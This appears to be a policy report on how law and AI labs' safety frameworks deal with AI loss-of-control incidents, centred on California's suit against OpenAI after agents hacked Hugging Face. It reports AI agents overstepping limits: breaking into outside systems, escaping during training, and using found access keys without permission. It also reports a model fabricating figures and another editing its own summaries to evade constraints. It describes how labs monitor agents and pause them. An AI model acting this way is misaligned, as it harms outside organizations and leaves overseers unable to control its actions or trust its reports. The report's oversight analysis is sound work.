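Meta has also said that its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic or Meta incidents either. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that the law left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn. She said a cyberattack could be very significant without causing $1 billion in damage.

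Voluntary disclosure leaves gaps too. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* (2026) reports that on September 16 OpenAI published a policy of disclosing such incidents "even when significance is uncertain". California sued the company two months later, alleging that it had publicly disclosed 27 loss-of-control incidents but admitted more than 80 to investigators, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI told NPR, which KPBS cites, that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major lab had identified.

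No court has tested the allegation. The 80 alleged incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks by agents, and many may have been minor. But if the numbers are right, more than 50 were still unpublished in mid-November, and outsiders cannot tell whether agents deceived OpenAI in any of them.

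## Can lawsuits and general law cover what AI statutes leave out?

General law fills some of the gaps. Its rules on negligence, defective products, hacking and deception have no computing threshold or revenue test, so they can apply to a startup, a distilled model or a model that never leaves the lab. But most of them apply only after a person or company has been harmed, and none requires a lab to have a contingency plan.

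Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, argues that existing laws apply to AI companies. In WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026), she pointed out that it is already illegal to hack websites, deceive customers or sell defective products. Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* quotes her as saying "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books."

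Officials in both parties agree with much of this. In January 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told companies that existing state law covers both the development and use of AI (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Legal Advisories on the Application of California Law*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC under President Trump, also wants the government to use the legal tools it already has (The Straits Times, *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*).

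The argument for relying on general law is most persuasive where an AI statute depends on a list, because a general duty to take reasonable care doesn't require a legislature to predict what will go wrong, as a list does. California officials, for example, found nothing in SB 53's list of reportable incidents that covered the July break-in at Hugging Face.

### Negligence and defective products

To win a negligence case, a claimant must prove that the lab owed it a duty of care, that the lab breached that duty, and that the breach caused harm the law compensates. Hugging Face, for example, would have to prove all three if it sued OpenAI for negligence over the July attack.

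Duty would probably be the easiest part of a negligence claim to establish. California law generally requires people and companies to take reasonable care not to injure others, and courts consider whether the harm was foreseeable. In the state's suit, Attorney General Bonta notes that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

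To decide whether OpenAI breached its duty of care, the court would ask what a reasonably careful lab would have done. Hugging Face could point out that OpenAI let the test continue after an alert on June 27. OpenAI could answer that the industry has no settled standard for testing hacking agents and that other labs have had similar trouble. Common practice counts as evidence of reasonable care, but courts can find that a whole industry has been careless.

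Causation depends on what would have happened otherwise. If OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet on June 27, they probably could not have attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI might reply that the agents got in through two flaws in Hugging Face's own software, which IBTimes UK describes, and a court could reduce the damages for that reason. But OpenAI could not simply blame the agents, because a California law stops developers from arguing in their defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026).

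A misuse case would be much harder to prove. If a terrorist made a pathogen with a model's help, victims would have to show that the help mattered, that proper safeguards would have prevented it, and that the terrorist's own crime did not break the legal link to the lab. The lab would hold most of the evidence, and there might be no record at all if the terrorist had run an open-weight model at home.

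Negligence law may also fail to cover some losses from accidents that spread through connected systems, because it often denies compensation for purely financial losses to people who had no contract with the defendant. If a faulty update made thousands of companies reject valid invoices, many of the unpaid suppliers might have no claim against the lab, however careless it had been.

Under strict product liability, a claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused an injury, but need not prove carelessness. A product can be defective because of its design or the lack of an adequate warning. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges both defects, first under strict liability and then under negligence. One test of a design is whether it is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the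 Creator of ChatGPT*, the plaintiff argues that OpenAI's systems fail that test, partly because the company removed safety measures it had once considered essential.

These theories suit cases in which a chatbot harms its user. Florida used them when it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The suit makes ten claims, including negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office also seeks to hold Altman personally liable.

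Product liability law is a poor fit for AI models used internally because it applies to companies that supply products. OpenAI had not supplied anyone with the research model that did most of the damage in July. Lawyers also dispute whether software is a product. Negligence law doesn't require a company to have supplied anything, so it can cover carelessness with a model used only internally.

### Computer crime and intent

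The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization. Some offenses under the act require only that the intruder caused damage recklessly, but the access must still be intentional. An engineer who tells an agent to break into a rival's servers has that intent and is using the agent as a tool.

FTC chair Ferguson resists describing agents as actors that "break loose". According to The Straits Times, he said that reviews of incidents like the July attack had shown the systems carrying out their instructions. That may be true in a broad sense, because OpenAI did ask for hacking. But the instruction was to attack a test target, not Hugging Face, and a prosecutor would have to prove that somebody meant to enter a computer without permission.

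The agent can't supply the missing intent, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. To convict a company, prosecutors usually rely on what its employees did and knew. An employee who saw an agent inside another company's servers and left it running might come close to the necessary intent, but one who misread an alert was at most careless, which is not enough. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, similarly warns that criminal hacking laws may not cover the acts of autonomous agents as fully as consumer protection law does.

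Anthropic's three incidents would be even harder to prosecute, because its staff thought the tests were offline. Victims of hacking can also sue under the federal act, but they have the same difficulty proving intent.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has said that people who create an AI that does illegal things should face liability or criminal sanctions, according to Common Dreams. The existing hacking statute doesn't make it a crime to run a hacking agent recklessly, but Congress could, much as states punish reckless driving.

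### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta avoided the question of criminal intent by bringing a civil case. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims.

The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other organizations' systems without authorization. The complaint describes the attack on Hugging Face, which allegedly involved about 700 agents, and a June incident in which agents obtained non-public data from Australian government websites.

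The deception part of this claim shares a weakness with SB 53, because a lab that promises little has less to lie about. The ban on unfair practices is more useful against such a lab, since it doesn't depend on what the company told anyone.

The second claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that unreasonably harms a community or a considerable number of people. Cities have used it against polluters. California argues that unsafe testing endangers businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this danger outweighs the social value of the tests. The state doesn't have to show that anyone has died.

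Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. California courts made paint companies pay to deal with lead paint in old homes, but Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a nuisance judgment against an opioid maker in 2021. OpenAI could argue that it harmed a few identifiable organizations rather than the public. At Hugging Face, the agents reached only five customer datasets, according to IBTimes UK. The state's best answer is that the danger continues. It alleges that on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent escaped during training. OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but the training run allegedly continued for two hours before reviewers stepped in.

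#### What California wants the court to order

The state wants injunctions that would change how OpenAI operates, including an order to end the alleged nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to restore money or property gained through unfair competition and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

The civil penalties are up to $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If the court treated each of the 80 alleged losses of control as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be:

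80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That would be trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if, for example, the court counted each person who received a misleading safety statement as a separate violation. With a million recipients, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. Even so, the injunction probably matters more, because it could force OpenAI to change its testing.

Press accounts of the suit don't mention SB 53, and neither of the two claims they describe is brought directly under it. The state could still use SB 53 to support the first claim, since a business practice can be "unlawful" because it breaks another statute. SB 53's penalties are higher, but Bonta may have preferred laws that don't depend on whether the July attack met SB 53's definitions.

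OpenAI denies that it has been secretive or careless. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI also objects that the suit singles it out. That may be a good argument for a law covering the whole industry, but other labs' carelessness wouldn't excuse OpenAI's.

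Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September. The attorney general's office says OpenAI still hasn't answered its detailed questions about other incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The lawsuit gives the state another way to get answers, because a court can order a defendant to hand over evidence, while SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power.

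### Other states and the FTC

Fifteen other state attorneys general, including those of Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, sent OpenAI a joint letter in response to the July attack. They believe OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told the company to preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show the tests were safe.

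The letter's last demand resembles licensing, but if OpenAI refused, each state would have to sue and persuade a judge to order compliance.

The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands ran to 50 pages and covered security failures, safeguards, user privacy and promotional materials, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies. It did not confirm whether these included OpenAI's leaders, according to UA.News' *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives*.

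These demands are binding, unlike the federal government's voluntary tests, and they could cover internal use. The FTC can act against "unfair" or "deceptive" practices. In 2024 Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented when the agency penalized Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that people can't avoid, and that the agency should not punish a developer because others might misuse a general-purpose tool. On that view, the FTC could more easily pursue OpenAI for an attack by its own test agents than it could pursue a lab whose model helped a customer commit a crime.

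The FTC usually can't impose a civil penalty for a first violation of its general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company disobeys it. Khan told WBOI that she doubted the agency would seriously investigate chief executives who have private lunches with the president.

### The promises OpenAI made in 2025

Two states have already used general law to obtain safety commitments from a lab before any catastrophe. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted to move its business into a for-profit company. California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could have complicated or even blocked the change. That September their attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the deaths of ChatGPT users and asked for more information about its safety precautions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, left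 the choice of safety methods to the company, saying "We're interested in the outcome" (The San Francisco Standard, *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*, 2025).

Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring after signing a binding agreement with the company. The agreement included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Under the terms Delaware announced, the committee can require OpenAI to halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

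The agreement therefore names a decision-maker and an action, which SB 53 doesn't require. But the power to halt a release would have done little about the July agents, because they escaped during testing. The agreement also binds only OpenAI. The states obtained it because the company needed their consent to restructure, and they lack that leverage over a lab that doesn't need their approval.

### Can a court act before the harm?

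Unlike damages, an injunction can be granted before an injury occurs. In September 2026 Florida asked the judge in its case to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight states that sued OpenAI in October want a court to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, a Reuters report from November, reported that the Florida motion was still pending. It also reported that, after Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

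A group of nonprofits sued five companies on November 12. The nonprofits want an immediate ban on developing or deploying anything more capable than each company's best current model, according to Athrappully. Public Citizen, one of the plaintiffs, says in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* that it is asking the court to apply existing law.

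If the nonprofits won, general law would do more than any AI statute in the United States. But they face serious obstacles. Unlike the attorney general, a private party suing under the Unfair Competition Law must show that it has itself lost money or property. A judge would also have to decide which model counts as "more capable" and then supervise the ban, without specialist staff.

Lawsuits are also slow. Judges can issue temporary orders within days, but someone has to know about the danger and bring them evidence. California sued four months after Hugging Face announced the break-in. No judge could have stopped the agents during the July attack, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whose they were.

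### When the damage exceeds what a lab can pay

Victims who win a lawsuit can collect only what the defendant can pay. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. OpenAI had about $300 million in insurance for emerging AI risks in 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. If a lab with both amounts, $131.3 billion in total, caused a pandemic costing $1 trillion and spent everything on compensation, victims would receive about 13 cents for each dollar they lost.

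The lab's stock market value might be much higher, but its shares would probably collapse after such a disaster, and shareholders don't have to pay a company's debts. Suppliers and lenders would also want their money.

The shortfall gives the lab less reason to be careful. Suppose the pandemic has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a precaution costing $3 billion a year would prevent it.

| | Calculation | Expected yearly cost |
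|---|---|---|
| Harm to everyone | 1% × $1 trillion | $10 billion |
| Compensation the lab would pay | 1% × $131.3 billion | $1.3 billion |

The precaution is well worth its cost to society, but a lab that considered only its legal costs would save money by skipping it. This problem arises only in very large disasters. This lab could easily pay for $1 billion in damage, the threshold for a catastrophic risk under US state laws.

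Compulsory insurance is one possible remedy. An insurer that might have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect the lab, charge more for dangerous practices or refuse to insure it. If labs could not operate without insurance, a refusal would work like denying the lab a license. US law already requires nuclear reactor operators to buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, to contribute to a shared pool, although it caps their total liability.

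Insurers may not be willing to cover catastrophic AI failures. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Some insurers are already excluding AI from ordinary policies. Legislators could require a smaller amount of cover. That would still bring in an outside inspector, but it would leave most of the catastrophic loss uninsured.

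Courts could also award punitive damages after near misses, charging a lab for the disaster it risked as well as the smaller harm it caused. In the example, the lab escapes about $8.7 billion of expected cost each year, so with one near miss a year, a court would have to add roughly that amount to each award to restore the incentive.

Existing law makes an award of that size very unlikely. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If a near miss cost its victim $10 million, a ninefold award would add $90 million, about 1% of what the example requires. If a near miss injured nobody, there would usually be no claim for damages.

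## What do the labs' published safety frameworks say they will do in an emergency?

In their safety frameworks, the labs explain in some detail how they decide whether a model is safe enough to release, but they say much less about what they would do after a model escaped or helped someone build a weapon. OpenAI has an incident response plan but has published only an outline of it. Since the attack on Hugging Face, it has also announced a firmer rule for its own research, under which staff who receive the most serious kind of alert should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

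### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and most later ones follow the same design. A company lists abilities that would make a model much more dangerous, tests new models for them, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that has any of them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two thresholds in each of three areas.

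| Area | "High" threshold | "Critical" threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work of making one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of significant software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack |
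| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them while OpenAI is still developing it.

OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. It may follow up with slower work, such as asking specialists to probe the model or running a study in a biology lab. If the model has reached a threshold, staff write a report on how it could cause severe harm and how well the safeguards would prevent this. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then makes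 the decision, and can do so without the group's involvement. The board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI's framework is meant for severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An accident that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under California's SB 53 but might not meet OpenAI's definition.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, uses the lower legal threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion. The company published it in May 2026 to meet its obligations under SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) calls the older framework the foundation of its approach and says the newer one applies relevant parts of it to specific legal duties.

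### What would make a lab stop

OpenAI's clearest promise to stop is that, if a model reaches the Critical threshold, it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This goes further than SB 53, which doesn't require a lab to stop at any level of danger, but OpenAI itself writes the standard that determines when the halt ends.

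The threshold appears to have had some effect in the summer of 2026. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one stage of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that it was holding back its largest planned run of that kind. Its reasons were early evidence that a model called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and the attack on Hugging Face. The threshold may therefore not have been enough on its own to prompt these steps.

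OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). A Critical rating therefore requires a company to add safeguards, but the company can release the model once it thinks those safeguards are sufficient.

The promise to halt doesn't cover every danger. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the company can measure it and has a sufficiently developed account of how it could cause severe harm. It put "autonomous replication and adaptation", which includes a model's ability to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown, in a separate research category. The response listed for a model with this ability is to "convert Autonomous Replication and Adaptation to a Tracked Category". Staff would then start tracking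 the danger, but the listed response doesn't specify what they should do about the model.

The newer framework does include loss of control. It describes three tiers, and at the highest one, monitoring can no longer reliably show whether a model is evading human control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers "exploratory" and doesn't attach a particular action to any of them. Its general rule is not to release a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but it gives no number for those levels.

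Other developers made comparable promises in frameworks they published in 2025.

| Framework | Condition | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model reaches a "critical capability level" | Review the case for its safety before release; aim to inform governments if it poses a material, unmitigated risk to public safety |
| Meta, February 2025 | The remaining risk is "high" or "critical" | Don't release the model if the risk is high; stop development if it is critical |
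| Microsoft, February 2025 | The company can't sufficiently mitigate a risk | Pause development and deployment |
| Amazon, February 2025 | A model exceeds a critical threshold without adequate safeguards | Don't release it |
| xAI, August 2025 | The company learns of an imminent, significantly harmful event | Contact law enforcement, cut off the accounts involved and, if necessary, temporarily shut the system down |
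| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, July 2025 | A model crosses a "red line" | Suspend development or deployment |

Most of these promises are to hold a model back. That would help if tests revealed the danger in time, but the promises don't cover how staff should respond to a model that is already causing harm. xAI's promise comes closest to an emergency procedure, because it covers an event that may already be under way and includes a shutdown. But xAI would first have to judge that leaving the system on made a catastrophe materially more likely, and it set no deadline for that judgment.

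Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, has main sections on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance, but none devoted to emergencies. Anthropic covers its response to safety incidents in a separate compliance framework, published in December 2025 because of SB 53. Earlier in 2025, it had also promised to prepare internal procedures for events such as a theft of model weights, and to practice them in exercises.

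### OpenAI's plan for an incident under way

OpenAI calls its unpublished plan the AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The Frontier Governance Framework outlines how it works. OpenAI may learn of an incident through automated monitoring or from an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then decide whether it qualifies as a safety incident, judge how severe it is, and tell the appropriate teams. Response teams investigate and, if necessary, "take action to mitigate and contain incidents". Afterwards they look for a longer-term fix and may review what went wrong.

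That is a sensible sequence, but an outsider can't tell how it would work in a real incident. Suppose an agent copies a password and starts logging into a supplier's servers. The outline doesn't specify how severe that would be, which team would take charge or how soon anyone would have to cut the agent off. A separate plan covers some cybersecurity incidents, and the framework doesn't specify which plan takes priority when both apply.

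The rules OpenAI announced in August are more specific. They work as follows:

1. Detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.
2. Those investigators check the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior or attempts to defeat safeguards.
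3. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. The teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system picking up concerning activity. If both steps took the full time, the pause would come an hour after that:

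30 minutes to alert staff + 30 minutes to investigate = 60 minutes

A nuclear plant's staff, by comparison, have 15 minutes to declare an emergency. OpenAI's limit may be quick enough for an attack that unfolds over several days, as the one on Hugging Face did, but it gives a faster agent a long time to act. Pausing by default when uncertain is still sound, because otherwise the teams could let a run continue while they argued about what an alert meant.

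The monitoring is required when a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during evaluations or training by trial and reward. For Astra, it is required whenever the model uses tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, which gives a lab under commercial pressure a reason to cut back on it.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule appeared in two blog posts. SB 53 requires a lab to follow its published framework, but it isn't clear whether a blog post counts as part of that framework. OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding the rule to its framework.

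#### The five-part test

The table shows whether OpenAI's two frameworks and its August announcements settle each of the five matters that a contingency plan has to settle. The unpublished plan may settle more.

| | Stated | Vague | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary | What counts as a safety incident, and how severe it is | A trigger for withdrawing a released model |
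| Decision-maker | The chief executive or a delegate for releases; the paged teams for an immediate pause | Who has the final word if those teams disagree | Any outside official with a say |
| Action | Pause the activity if 30 minutes pass without proof of a false alarm | "Mitigate and contain" other incidents | Steps to take once weights have left the company |
| Notification | Page the safety, security and research teams | Report to "appropriate authorities within the required deadlines" | A deadline for warning victims or other labs |
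| Rehearsal | Continuous tests of security and safeguards | Whether those tests involve the people who would respond | A schedule of emergency drills |

OpenAI says its reforms after the Hugging Face attack include making its internal plan clearer about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and setting clearer rules on when to escalate a concern. It hasn't published those rules. It eventually wants a fully autonomous shutdown procedure for the most severe problems. That would avoid the delay while people investigate, but a false alarm could interrupt valuable work, and staff would still need a way to stop a model that the system had missed.

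OpenAI's published framework has a "fast track" for risks that develop quickly. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group can ask the group to review a report urgently, and should coordinate with company leaders on any immediate response. The framework sets no deadline for either. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which had assessed the most serious risks, in late July 2026 and divided its work among other teams. The new arrangement could work well, but several teams may now have to coordinate a response that one specialist team might have led.

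The frameworks say even less about withdrawing a released model. OpenAI promises that if it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it will validate the information and "review the sufficiency of" those safeguards. Its board can order a change of course, which could include withdrawing the model. Neither framework sets out what evidence would lead to a withdrawal, or how customers such as hospitals would cope if a model they relied on were withdrawn.

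OpenAI has weakened its commitment to rehearsing for emergencies. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, recommended safety drills at least once a year. The 2025 version "deprioritized" them in favor of continuously attacking the company's own safeguards to see whether they hold, which OpenAI called a more durable approach. Unlike a drill, these tests don't show whether people know what to do in an emergency, or whether the person with authority answers the phone.

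### What a company can't take back

A company can shut down only the copies of a model that it controls. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the internal model that led the July attack, but it could not have quarantined a copy on someone else's computer.

OpenAI's framework treats releasing a model's weights as a significant change that may require a new assessment. It suggests that testers retrain a model before OpenAI releases the weights, to approximate what an attacker could do with it. These checks have to come first because OpenAI can't recall the weights afterwards.

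Theft has the same result, though the company didn't choose it. OpenAI says it protects unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and a requirement that more than one person approve access. These measures make theft harder to carry out or easier to detect. After a theft, most of the useful actions depend on other people. Police can look for the thief, cloud companies can search their servers for the model, and likely targets can strengthen their defenses. The lab would need to tell them quickly what the stolen model can do, but OpenAI's published documents don't commit it to a deadline for doing so.

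A company can't take back dangerous information, either. If a model has already given someone a working recipe for a pathogen, closing the account only prevents further help. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI recognizes that safeguards inside the company have limits. Its guidance on a model with Critical biological abilities includes contributing to "improved public policy and pandemic preparedness", but doesn't specify what the company would contribute.

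### Promises that depend on competitors

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. OpenAI has two and plans to review each at least once a year. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, but company leaders decide whether to adopt them. For its legal framework, OpenAI follows SB 53's 30-day deadline for publishing and justifying material changes. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

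Companies should be able to revise their frameworks, because a safeguard that works against one model may fail against the next, and a company may find a better test than the one it promised to use. The more controversial clauses let a company take fewer safety precautions because a rival is taking fewer.

OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI must also announce the change publicly and share information showing that its safeguards are still more protective.

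The reasoning is strongest for misuse. If terrorists can already get the same help from an unprotected model, a second company's strict safeguards won't prevent much. The reasoning is weaker for loss of control, because OpenAI's model would be no less dangerous if it escaped after a rival's did, and the world would then have two runaway models to deal with. OpenAI's condition on overall risk might rule out weaker safeguards in that case, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the condition was met.

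The condition that OpenAI must keep stronger safeguards than its rival is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it may only slow one down. If the rival releases a model with almost no protection, OpenAI could cut its own safeguards to slightly above that level and still meet the condition.

Anthropic has changed its position more fundamentally. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the original policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organization GovAI, explains that under the early versions the company would have had to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. GovAI describes the version released on February 24, 2026 as substantially updated.

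When Anthropic (2026) announced that version, it called the policy a "voluntary framework" and promised more transparency and accountability in its decisions. Its main argument for dropping the unilateral commitment was that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The July version still has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

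Anthropic's argument has some merit. A lab that stops may lose its influence over the technology, along with the researchers and money it needs to make later models safer. But a promise to stop is most valuable when a lab has much to lose by stopping, as it does when it faces strong competition. If every leading lab waits for the others to stop, they could all continue past a point where each would prefer to stop. The new condition also requires Anthropic to judge whether it is ahead, which is hard when rivals keep their best models private.

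A company can still slow down voluntarily, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, but outsiders can't rely on the frameworks to predict when a lab will do so.

### OpenAI's promise to disclose incidents

OpenAI made a different kind of commitment on September 16, 2026, when it introduced a system for publishing cases in which its models behave in unintended ways. It released six initial reports with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. OpenAI had promised the system after confirming that its agents had filled a German wiki with their own material. That incident didn't clearly fit the EU code's categories of security breach and serious harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

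Any employee can flag a case. Senior safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate it and whether to publish. They put each case on one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes:

| Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Needs a minor investigation | 12 business days |
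| Needs a larger investigation, possibly including a warning to people outside the company | No fixed timetable |

The attack on Hugging Face would have been on the slowest track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The most serious cases may therefore take longest to reach the public. OpenAI has reason to wait, because complex cases often involve other organizations and publishing an unrepaired security flaw could help attackers. But it could publish a short notice first and the details later, as it did in July.

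Most of the initial cases were much smaller. In one, a user asked for a company's earnings figures, and the model searched for exposed access keys and used them without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up. In another, an unreleased model edited the summaries it used to continue its own work so that it could disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of this, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

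Neither of those accounts suggests the death, injury or enormous damage that most of SB 53's reporting categories require, so in this respect OpenAI's system covers more than the law does. Each report is to explain what happened, whether it caused harm and how OpenAI discovered it. Other labs could use the reports to look for the same behavior in their own models.

The system also has limits. Employees can ask for publication but can't insist on it. OpenAI warned that the six cases don't show how often its models misbehave, so readers can't tell from them whether the problem is getting worse. Publication may also come late. One case dated from October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, about eleven months before the public heard of it. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often waited until it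 could put several cases into one report.

OpenAI presented the system as a first step toward an industry standard. It plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators, and is working on ways to report safety incidents to the US government. For now, the published targets are for informing the public, and six business days would be too long for an official who needed to act during an attack.

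### How researchers have compared the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The most common gaps included the lack of a numerical limit on acceptable risk and the lack of a capability level at which the company would pause development. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%.

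Scores like these depend on the criteria and on the researchers' judgment. They rate published documents, so a lab could score badly despite having excellent unpublished procedures, or score well despite ignoring what it wrote. The study also predates OpenAI's legal framework and Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, but its finding about pausing still suggests that vague stopping rules are common across the industry.

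*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) examines coordination between organizations. It makes a conceptual argument rather than scoring the frameworks, using examples from the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and comparisons with nuclear safety, pandemics and critical infrastructure. Mengesha argues that the labs' policies concentrate on prevention and are written as if it will succeed. Their triggers also deal with one hazard at a time, inside one company.

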